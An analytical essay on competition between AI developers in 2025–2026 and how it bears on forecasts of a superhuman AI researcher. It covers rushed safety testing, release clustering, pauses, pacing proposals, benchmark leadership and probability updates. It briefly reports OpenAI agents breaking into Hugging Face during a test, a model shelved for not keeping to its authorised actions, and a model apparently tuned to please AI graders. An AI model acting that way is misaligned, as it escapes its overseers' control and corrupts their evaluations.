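Information about rivals can therefore speed up the race or help slow it down. Two developers may both hurry if a benchmark shows them level or an outside assessment finds that one has doubled its pace. But developers who can't see each other's progress will find it hard to trust an agreement to slow down. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan cites, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Sharing the discoveries themselves has a different effect from revealing who is ahead. In Gan's own model, the race ends if every lab publishes its discoveries at once, because nobody can then get ahead.

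People seem to behave somewhat as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a laboratory game and found that a taste for risk alone didn't explain unsafe choices. Players also reacted to their opponents' moves and to the fear of losing, and early unsafe moves tended to lead to more. A game with modest stakes is weak evidence of how OpenAI's board would act, but it suggests that cautious people can end up in a reckless race.

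None of this gives a date for AGI. Armstrong and colleagues' model determines who wins the race and how safely, but it is consistent with the winner finishing next year or in 2060. Estimating how much sooner AGI comes when developers skimp on safety requires knowing how long the omitted precautions would have taken.

### OpenAI's "code red" and shorter safety tests

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and within two weeks Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red". According to The Wall Street Journal and The Information, he ordered them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo.

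OpenAI's code red, a response to a rival's success, moved the launch of GPT-5.2 forward by a few weeks at most. No developer can train and test a flagship model in ten days, and OpenAI's executives said that GPT-5.2 had been in the works for months. The effect on research is harder to see. The code red could have sped it up or slowed it down, because staff who left the advertising project to make ChatGPT quicker and more reliable weren't necessarily working on anything that would bring AGI closer.

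A developer in a hurry can save time most easily on safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

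If a developer cut the wait before release from six months to one week, and everything else stayed the same, its public models would jump ahead by about 7 ECI points. That is a large gain, but it would happen only once and come entirely from the shorter wait. A developer that did no safety testing would still have to invent and train the next model. Reports of rushed testing are therefore much weaker evidence about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive than they seem, though they are good evidence that the race makes developers take more risk.

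### The releases of September and November 2026

The race was at its most visible in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. November was busier still. TecAdmin lists eight models in ten days:

| Date | Developer | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
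| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 16 November | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

If three developers each launched one flagship at a random time every quarter, all three launches would fall within the same ten days in only about 3% of quarters. So the developers were probably watching each other or aiming at the same dates. Anthropic, for example, had its flotation on 19 November.

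But launches that are close together aren't necessarily early. If a company finishes a model in October and holds it until a rival launches, the two launches are close together because one was delayed.

The clearest sign of competition was in prices. Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Eight days later, OpenAI cut Astra's prices by 20%, to the same level. OpenAI also advertised Astra directly against Fable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison was slightly uneven because Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

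Low prices could bring transformative AI forward because more businesses can afford to use the models. But low prices aren't evidence that a more capable model is closer.

#### Did the ECI rise faster?

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best public test of whether research also sped up. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the frontier rose 16 points in nearly 13 months, or about 15 a year. The AI Futures Project was already using that rate in August, before the autumn launches.

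So the period that included the code red and the September launches shows no faster progress on this measure. The result depends on the dates chosen, though. If we stop in mid-August 2026, when the frontier stood at 161, the rate is about 11 points a year. Starting from the 161 and stopping at Astra's launch gives an implausibly high rate of more than 60. A single release can move the frontier by a third of a year's progress in one day, so a growth rate measured over a few months is almost meaningless.

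It is too early to tell whether progress had sped up by November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that these two models top the index, and Zvi rates them as equals. If the frontier kept rising by 15 points a year after GPT-6 Astra, the best model in mid-November should score about 169. If the pace had doubled, it should score about 172. One unusually good or bad model could hide that three-point gap. Hong also tested the two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

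Faster progress can also cause more frequent releases, rather than result from them. Suppose a developer launches a new flagship whenever it has gained 3 points. At 15 points a year, it will launch one about every ten weeks, which is roughly how long Anthropic and OpenAI took to replace their September flagships. At 30 points a year, it would launch one about every five weeks, even if it had no competitors. Frequent releases alone therefore can't show that competition is speeding up research.

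Many releases don't advance the frontier. Google's Hydrogen is a small, cheap model, and Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Two of the eight models in the November table reached the top of the index.

METR attributed most of the acceleration it found in Anthropic's research to AI. The acceleration began in late 2025, when the race was getting more intense, so it could also be cited as evidence that competition speeds up research. Fear of OpenAI and Google may well have pushed Anthropic to use AI in its research as quickly as it could, in which case competition contributed indirectly, but nobody has measured how much. I think the race has so far brought releases, price cuts and risks forward more clearly than it has brought AGI forward.

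### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers also slowed down in 2026, sometimes because they had to. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. After further trouble with its agents in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and the use of tools by its most capable models, the Associated Press reported.

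On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

These are better evidence of restraint than any essay, because OpenAI gave up a launch in the middle of a race. But they were short. At the usual pace, a complete two-week halt would mean about 0.6 ECI points of lost progress, and OpenAI halted only some of its training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after its predecessor was due in October. Customers waited a little longer for a new flagship, and OpenAI's researchers could still use what they had learned from the shelved model.

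### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026). Signatories could agree on having the option to slow down and still disagree about when to use it.

"Pace" is also a vaguer word than "pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Daniel Eth's explanation that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not bolting a rocket engine to the back of the car. Another commenter there wanted a speed limit but had no idea how to measure the speed. According to Zvi, OpenAI later suggested using the perplexity of its base models, meaning how badly they predict the next piece of a text before any further training. Developers could at least agree on that number,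 although later training can make a model much more useful while leaving its base model unchanged.

Amodei took up the word in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", where he urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Under his three-step plan, developers would first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and finally governments would negotiate with authoritarian states.

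Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which involves no slowing. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the second step needs a waiver from the US government, because antitrust law stops competitors from simply agreeing to go slower. KSL notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was calling for a slower pace while METR's staff were at the company measuring a doubled one. His call is consistent with that pace if he meant that everyone should slow down together, but the doubling shows how little the call changed by itself.

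In his second essay, on 30 November, he went further and said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He still rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

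Six weeks with no work at all would set Anthropic back about 1.7 ECI points at the usual pace of progress, or 3.5 if that pace doubled. The actual loss should be lower, because smaller research projects are continuing, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Employees who haven't moved to safety work can also use the time to improve the methods for January's run.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors in its October filing that it would delay a new base model "for more than a month", so part of the announcement was not new. The newsletter concedes that a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, and therefore accepts that Anthropic did delay something. I agree, and would treat the delay as real but small.

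Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Such waits could slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer trains a better model every 90 days and can't start on the next until it is allowed to use the last. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16%, a 60-day wait would lengthen it by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would double it. These are upper limits, because researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait. But the more AI contributes to research, the closer the actual delay would be to these figures.

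Governments are the obstacle to a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's first essay, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan observes, sets no limit on speed.

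In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is one of the reasons its rivals are racing. Anthropic wants to lead so that its rivals copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". Zvi replies that rivals also copy its pursuit of superintelligence, and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. If he is right, a slower Anthropic would put less pressure on OpenAI and Google, and its restraint would count for more than the six weeks.

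### How a slowdown that depends on rivals enters a forecast

When Lifland and colleagues put a SAR in 2027, they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability, a reader has to put the slowdown back in:

P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

Suppose the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 20% with one. The overall chance is then 56% if the probability of a slowdown is 10%, and 48% if it is 30%. So an unlikely slowdown lowers the forecast only slightly, even if it would have a large effect.

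Particular care is needed when a developer promises to slow down if others do. Suppose three developers each have a 70% chance of keeping such a promise, and the US government has a 30% chance of allowing them to coordinate. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 10% chance that all three keep their promises and the government lets them coordinate, even though each developer can honestly say that it will probably keep its promise. The chances aren't quite independent, because a serious accident could change everyone's mind at once. That would make 10% too low, but the chance still can't exceed 30%, because the developers need the government's permission to coordinate.

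A conditional promise also commits a chief executive to little if he expects his rivals or the White House to refuse. Six weeks without pretraining is a greater sacrifice, though investors seem not to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day.

If only one developer slows down, the first arrival of AGI is delayed by at most that developer's lead over the next one. Suppose Anthropic is on course for a SAR in September 2027 and OpenAI in November. If Anthropic alone waits six months, OpenAI gets there first, and the first SAR arrives only two months later than it would have. If both wait six months, and the next developer is nine months behind Anthropic, the delay is the full six months. This assumes that rivals ignore the leader's restraint. In Gan's model, rivals partly match the leader's slowdown, though he warns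 that this depends on how the prize works.

The chance of a slowdown also depends on how fast AI is advancing. Zvi notes that timelines become longer if companies or governments decide to limit the pace, and they are most likely to do so when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Suppose again that a SAR would arrive by the end of 2027 in 60% of cases without a slowdown. Suppose also that a slowdown happens in 30% of those cases and 5% of the others, and always delays a SAR beyond 2027. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 20%, and the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 is 42%. Taking a fifth off the 60% would give 48%, which is too high because it treats a slowdown as equally likely in every case.

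The rise of about 15 points a year up to September 2026 already partly reflects small pauses, because it includes the weeks in August when OpenAI stopped some of its training. A forecaster who extends that trend has allowed for occasional pauses of that size, and should subtract from it only for slowdowns that are longer or involve more developers.

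## Judging who leads and whether the leader gets there first

In late November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had some evidence for claiming to have the best AI model. Who leads matters because a developer that slows down alone delays AGI by at most its lead, and because people often assume that whoever has the best model today will build AGI first.

### The rankings in November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Intelligence Index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, the other widely used ranking, does the same. Fable 5.2 took first place there from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Zvi gave the gaps between Fable and the models behind it. The scores are probably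 from version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, which OpenAI cited when it launched Astra.

| Model | Released | ECI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | **Joint first** | **65** |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | **Joint first** | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | Not in the top two | 61 |

Fable leads only at its maximum reasoning setting, where it scores 65, while at the cheaper "xhigh" setting the leaders tie at 62, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The setting also affects cost comparisons. OpenAI said Astra beat Fable at about 5% of the cost per task, but it ran Astra at xhigh and Fable at its maximum, IBTimes UK reports.

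The choice of tests can matter even more. In early September, Fable 5.1 lost a five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in about a week, although neither model had changed. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores:

| Version of the Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered, and added harder tests. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, Astra got 33.2% of the tasks completely right and Fable got 26.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 added a test of workflow automation, on which Astra also did better than Fable.

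The company also now keeps 45% of its tests secret, up from 20%, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. So the new tests may have suited Astra, or part of Fable's old lead may have come from familiarity with public tests. The totals can't show which, and they can't be compared across versions. GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page has since risen to 57, after OpenAI replaced the model.

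A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI by two points in September and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Software is probably more relevant than mathematics to who will automate AI research first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that in the results published with Fable 5.2, Fable led on the coding test FrontierSWE v2 with 69.9%, but Google's Carbon led on business workflows with 53.9%.

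Cost could matter more to a developer than a few points. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. If those prices reflect how much computing each model uses, OpenAI could run more than twice as many agents as Fable's developer on the same number of chips. Prices include profit margins, though, so they are only a rough guide to what a developer pays to run its own model.

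Users don't always agree with the rankings either. Zvi reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would inflate its score on any benchmark that uses one. Feedback on Neon was mostly positive. Zvi quotes a user who said it had solved problems that Fable 5.2 couldn't. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Google's models unbeatable at running an experiment and analysing the results. Google employees had amplified most of the praise, but Piper's example is closer to AI research than most benchmarks are.

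### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or that competition may have become much fiercer since, with smaller and more frequent improvements. More frequent releases would shorten a model's time at the top even if the same company made all of them.

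OpenAI has more than once overtaken its own leading model. Its o1 replaced o1-mini in the lead, and together the two kept the company on top for 194 days. OpenAI also led for about seven months, from April to November 2025, with four models in a row: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 changes of leading developer since GPT-4. A developer has therefore stayed on top for a little over three months on average, about twice as long as the median model.

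Some of the changes also depend on tiny differences in score. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just short of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so it never counted as the leader. At the usual pace of progress, that gap would take about a week to close, and the uncertainty interval around each score was more than ten points wide.

Epoch AI has tried to handle this better by moving the index to a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Direct comparison helps because two scores can be uncertain for the same reason. If a benchmark is harder than Epoch AI assumed, both models' scores should rise, but their order may stay the same.

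Revisions to the scale make old and new scores hard to compare. Globaia puts the current frontier at 174, eight points above GPT-6 Astra's score in September. Part of that difference could come from a change in the scale. If none of it does, the scores would suggest that progress has at least doubled since September.

A launch that takes first place in the public ranking is weak evidence about who will build AGI. Suppose three developers start with equal chances, and the one that will build AGI first spends 40% of the time before then on top of the ranking, while each of the others spends 30%. Seeing a developer on top has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 30, or about 1.3, and raises its chance of winning from 33% to 40%. If AGI were eighteen months away and each leading model kept holding first place for seven weeks, about eleven more models would take first place before AGI arrived.

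Many launches don't change the ranking of developers. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Neon as only a small gain over Carbon, though it cost about 17% less per task. A buyer might switch to Neon to save money, but the launch hardly changes Google's chance of reaching AGI first.

### What public rankings miss

Public rankings show how developers' released models compare, but the race to a superhuman AI researcher also depends on how fast each developer is improving. If a developer trails the leader by two points but gains 17 points a year to the leader's 14, it will catch up in eight months.

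The company with the best public model is not necessarily ahead. OpenAI's models topped the ECI in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public. Both companies now have unreleased models that outsiders can't rank.

Computing power also helps in judging who leads, because developers need it for training, experiments and running AI systems that do research. But a developer can use it badly. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 147 for Grok 4.

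Research staff are harder to measure, since a few people with good judgement may matter more than hundreds of others. In April 2025 Meta's best model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133, nearly 12 points behind the leader. Mark Zuckerberg then hired researchers from rival developers, and a year later Meta's Muse Spark scored 155, about three points behind. Meta also spent heavily on chips, so the new staff don't explain all of the improvement, but it shows how quickly a company with enough money can recover.

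The use of AI in research may become the most important measure, but it has the worst data. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, but hasn't published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google. The finding therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead, since its rivals may have sped up just as much.

The ECI gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Anthropic's best public model was nearly four points behind OpenAI's in October 2025 and level with it by November 2026, a gain of about four points in thirteen months. If Anthropic had progressed at 30 points a year while OpenAI stayed at 15, it would have gained about 16 points and taken a large lead. So OpenAI probably sped up too, or Anthropic's acceleration is smaller on Epoch AI's index, or most of Anthropic's gain is in models it hasn't released.

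### How far open-weight and Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

These two numbers don't match well. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap should equal about seven months of progress. Epoch AI also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier. Four months therefore looks like an underestimate of how far open-weight developers lag.

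Open models may have fallen further behind since the summer. In July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November, Zvi saw a very large gap on the same index and no open model at Fable's level. The index had changed several times in between, so the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure how much ground open models lost.

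Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI found that American developers made every model that reached the frontier in that time. The Chinese lag overlaps with the open-weight lag because Chinese companies make many of the best open models, but the two aren't the same, since some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, are closed.

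Both lags compare released models, so they could understate the gap between laboratories:

true lag = public lag + leader's release lag − follower's release lag

If American developers hold their models for four months before release and Chinese developers for one, a seven-month Chinese lag in public releases means a true lag of ten months. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays well enough to make the correction with confidence.

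Followers have one large advantage, because matching last year's best model evidently takes much less training compute than building it did. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, roughly matched GPT-5 on the ECI with about a seventh of the training compute, if Epoch AI's estimates are right. But a developer can't overtake the leader only by matching its old models.

### What a two-month lead is worth

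GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two ECI points in September, which is a little under two months of progress. Suppose a leader needs about 12 more months to build a superhuman AI researcher and its rival about 14. If each estimate has a standard deviation of six months, each developer has about a two-thirds chance of finishing within six months of its expected date.

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the difference between the two finishing times has a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 months. The leader wins unless bad luck wipes out its two months:

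chance that the leader wins = Φ(2 ÷ 8.5) ≈ 59%

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. A two-month lead gives the leader only slightly better than even odds of reaching AGI first, because the uncertainty is much larger than the lead.

With more rivals, the leader has to beat the luckiest of them. The last column of the table below shows what happens if the leader's AI lets it work twice as fast as its rivals, so it needs only 6 months while they still need 14. The uncertainty stays the same.

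| Rivals, each two months behind | No lead | Two-month lead | Two-month lead and twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | **59%** | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 43% | 72% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% | 65% |
| 4 | 20% | 29% | 60% |

A leader with three equally close rivals is more likely to reach AGI first than any one of them, but one of the three will probably beat it. If the leader were moving twice as fast as its rivals, it would probably win even against four.

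Assuming independence may understate the value of the lead. If every developer is waiting for the same chips or the same breakthrough, a delay hits all of them and doesn't change their order. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two finishing times, the leader's chance of beating one rival rises from 59% to 70%. A lead also matters more near the end, when finishing times are less uncertain. If each developer's uncertainty shrank to two months and the errors were again independent, the leader's chance would be 76%.

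By the same calculation, a Chinese developer seven months behind the American leader would still get there first about one time in five, assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of six months. Its chance would be lower against several American developers, because it would have to beat all of them.

### Whether automated research would lock in a lead

People who expect a lock-in point out that AI could turn a small lead into a large one. The developer whose models are best at AI research improves them fastest, which makes them even better at research. Rivals can't buy the leader's newest model if the leader keeps it for its own use.

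Against this, rivals can copy. They can hire the leader's staff, read its papers, guess its methods from its products, or train their own models on its models' answers, a technique called distillation. A simple equation combines the two effects:

yearly change in the lead = (*k* − *c*) × current lead

Here *k* is how many extra points a year the leader gains for each point it is ahead, and *c* is the share of the gap that rivals close each year by copying. Suppose the lead is two points and *c* is 0.8. If *k* is 0.5, the lead shrinks at a rate of 0.6 points a year. If *k* is 1.5, it grows at a rate of 1.4 points a year, and keeps growing faster. Both sides can agree about how AI speeds up research but disagree about lock-in because they have different views of how fast rivals can copy.

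So far, copying seems to have been the stronger force. Leads have been short, and Meta recovered from a gap of nearly 12 points within a year. But almost all of this happened before AI contributed much to AI research, so it is better evidence about *c* than about *k*.

Anthropic's productivity figures allow a rough estimate of how much a better model would help the leader. Its staff reported twice as large a gain with the best internal model as with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A leader might have the newer model while a rival a few months behind has the older one. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, the leader would then find better methods √2, or about 1.4, times as fast as the rival. Its total progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, because progress also depends on growth in training compute, which AI doesn't speed up. This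 faster progress would raise the two-month leader's chance of beating one rival from 59% to about 71%.

In this model, a rival with twice as much computing power for experiments could find better methods as fast as the leader. Lock-in is therefore much more plausible if the developer with the best AI researchers also has the most chips. The leader keeps its advantage only while each new model makes researchers much more productive than the last one did. If the gains level off, the rival will have equally useful tools a few months later.

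Compounding could also be weak because research taste still comes mostly from people. Zvi reports that newer models do worse than older ones on TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of taste in AI safety research, when a shortcut is removed. He suggests that the models may simply have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. If people keep choosing the experiments, a rival can catch up by hiring them.

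Automation could also make copying harder. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI takes ideas but not the thousands of AI agents that tested them, and as agents do more of the work, each departing employee will know a smaller share of it. But McCandlish's worry about giving other developers "a roadmap" suggests Anthropic still thinks its methods are easy to copy once people know them.

If a leader were already pulling away in public, its models should stay on top for longer and its margin should grow. But in November 2026, two developers were tied on the ECI. A lock-in could still begin inside a company before any ranking showed it, especially if the leader stopped releasing its best models. Withholding them would deny rivals access to the models' answers, but would also cost the leader some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

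## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that some developer will have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2028, and then hears a chief executive say that one is coming soon. The likelihood ratio shows how far the 20% should move. The probabilities in the worked example are illustrative, and a reader can replace any of them.

### A worked update

Say the executive would predict a SAR "soon" in 90% of cases if one is going to arrive by the deadline, and in 70% of cases if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. A 20% chance means odds of 1:4, or 0.25, so

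0.25 × 1.29 ≈ 0.32, which is a chance of 0.32 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 24%

An independent audit then finds that AI is making the company's research much faster. If this finding is three times as likely when a SAR is near as when it isn't, then

0.32 × 3 ≈ 0.96, which is a chance of 0.96 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 49%

The executive's statement added 4 percentage points and the audit added 25. The table changes one input at a time:

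| Change to the example | After the statement | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | **49%** |
| Start at 5% | 6% | 17% |
| Start at 40% | 46% | 72% |
| Executive says "soon" in 85% of cases when it isn't | 21% | 44% |
| Executive says "soon" in 30% of cases when it isn't | 43% | 69% |
| Audit has a ratio of 1.5 | 24% | 33% |
| Audit has a ratio of 10 | 24% | 76% |

The starting probability matters a great deal. Two people who agree about the evidence can still end up at 17% and 72% because they started at 5% and 40%. The executive's statement is much stronger evidence if he rarely says "soon" without good reason, and it then counts as much as the audit.

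An audit measures the speed of research, but the forecast is about a date, so the audit's ratio is easy to set too high. In the earlier illustration for METR's report, the ratio was over 5 because auditors were assumed to report a speedup in 80% of cases where there is one and 15% where there isn't. If a real speedup exists in 80% of the cases where a SAR arrives by 2028 and in 10% of the others, the auditors will report a speedup in 67% of the first group and about 22% of the second, so the ratio for the date is only about 3. If real speedups are also common when no SAR arrives by 2028, say in 30% of those cases, the ratio drops to 1.9 and the forecast ends at 38%.

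If the executive had not said "soon", that would also have been evidence. It happens in 10% of cases if a SAR is near and 30% if it isn't, so the forecast would have fallen from 20% to 8%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use this argument to justify giving insiders' views some weight. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen, so some insiders' belief that they can must count for something. The three forecasters don't give it much weight, though, and note that many other researchers expect it later.

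### Five leaders and one piece of news

Suppose the heads of five developers all say "soon". Multiplying the odds by 1.29 five times raises the forecast from 20% to 47%, almost as much as the statement and the audit do together. That would be right only if each leader had formed that view independently.

If all five leaders are repeating the mood of the industry, four of their statements add nothing to the first and the forecast stays at 24%. If they repeat the mood half the time and think for themselves the other half, the five statements raise it to 30%. If they were truly independent, then under the same assumptions a single leader who declined to say "soon" would cancel out the other four and leave the forecast at 19%.

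The leaders of AI developers don't form their views independently. They read the same benchmark results and hire each other's staff, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They also answer each other in public. For example, Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Jensen Huang all responded to Amodei's September essay. The first three backed it, and Huang, according to The Indian Express, disagreed with it.

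The same thing happens among independent experts. On 11 November Geoffrey Hinton said he was terrified because the researcher Paul Christiano had been saying in his lectures that AI could take control within 18 months. Hinton planned to repeat this to a group of government leaders that Friday, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Christiano had changed his mind partly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relied on Anthropic's data. A minister who read about METR's findings and then heard from Christiano and Hinton might think three experts had independently reached the same conclusion. Hinton's alarm is some evidence that Christiano's argument is persuasive, but Hinton hadn't made a separate estimate.

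Forecasts that appear to use different methods can also rely on the same data. Zvi quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does and got nearly full automation by the end of 2027. Todd presented this as agreeing with other methods. The AI Futures Project also got late 2027 when it extrapolated the figures in November, but that agreement is to be expected because both forecasts extend the same trend.

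The starting probability can also cause double counting. Someone who takes 20% from a forecasting site and then adjusts it for the executive's statement has probably counted the statement twice, because the site's forecasters read the news too. The safest starting point is a forecast made before the statement, and it helps to ask what was new in the statement.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

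Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (April 2025), coding agents in the project's scenario, *AI 2027*, become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario was more a plausible story than a median forecast. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030, although the project's model gave December 2028.

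The group has revised its dates several times since:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (the group's rough figure) | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About 2029 | About 2030 |
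| November 2026 | SAR | **2027** | **2027** |

The group first moved its dates later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December 2025 update, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group had come to expect a smaller research speedup from AI before it could do all the coding. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the change as backpedalling. METR's assessment of November 2026 counts against that revision, since it found a large speedup while people were still doing much of the work.

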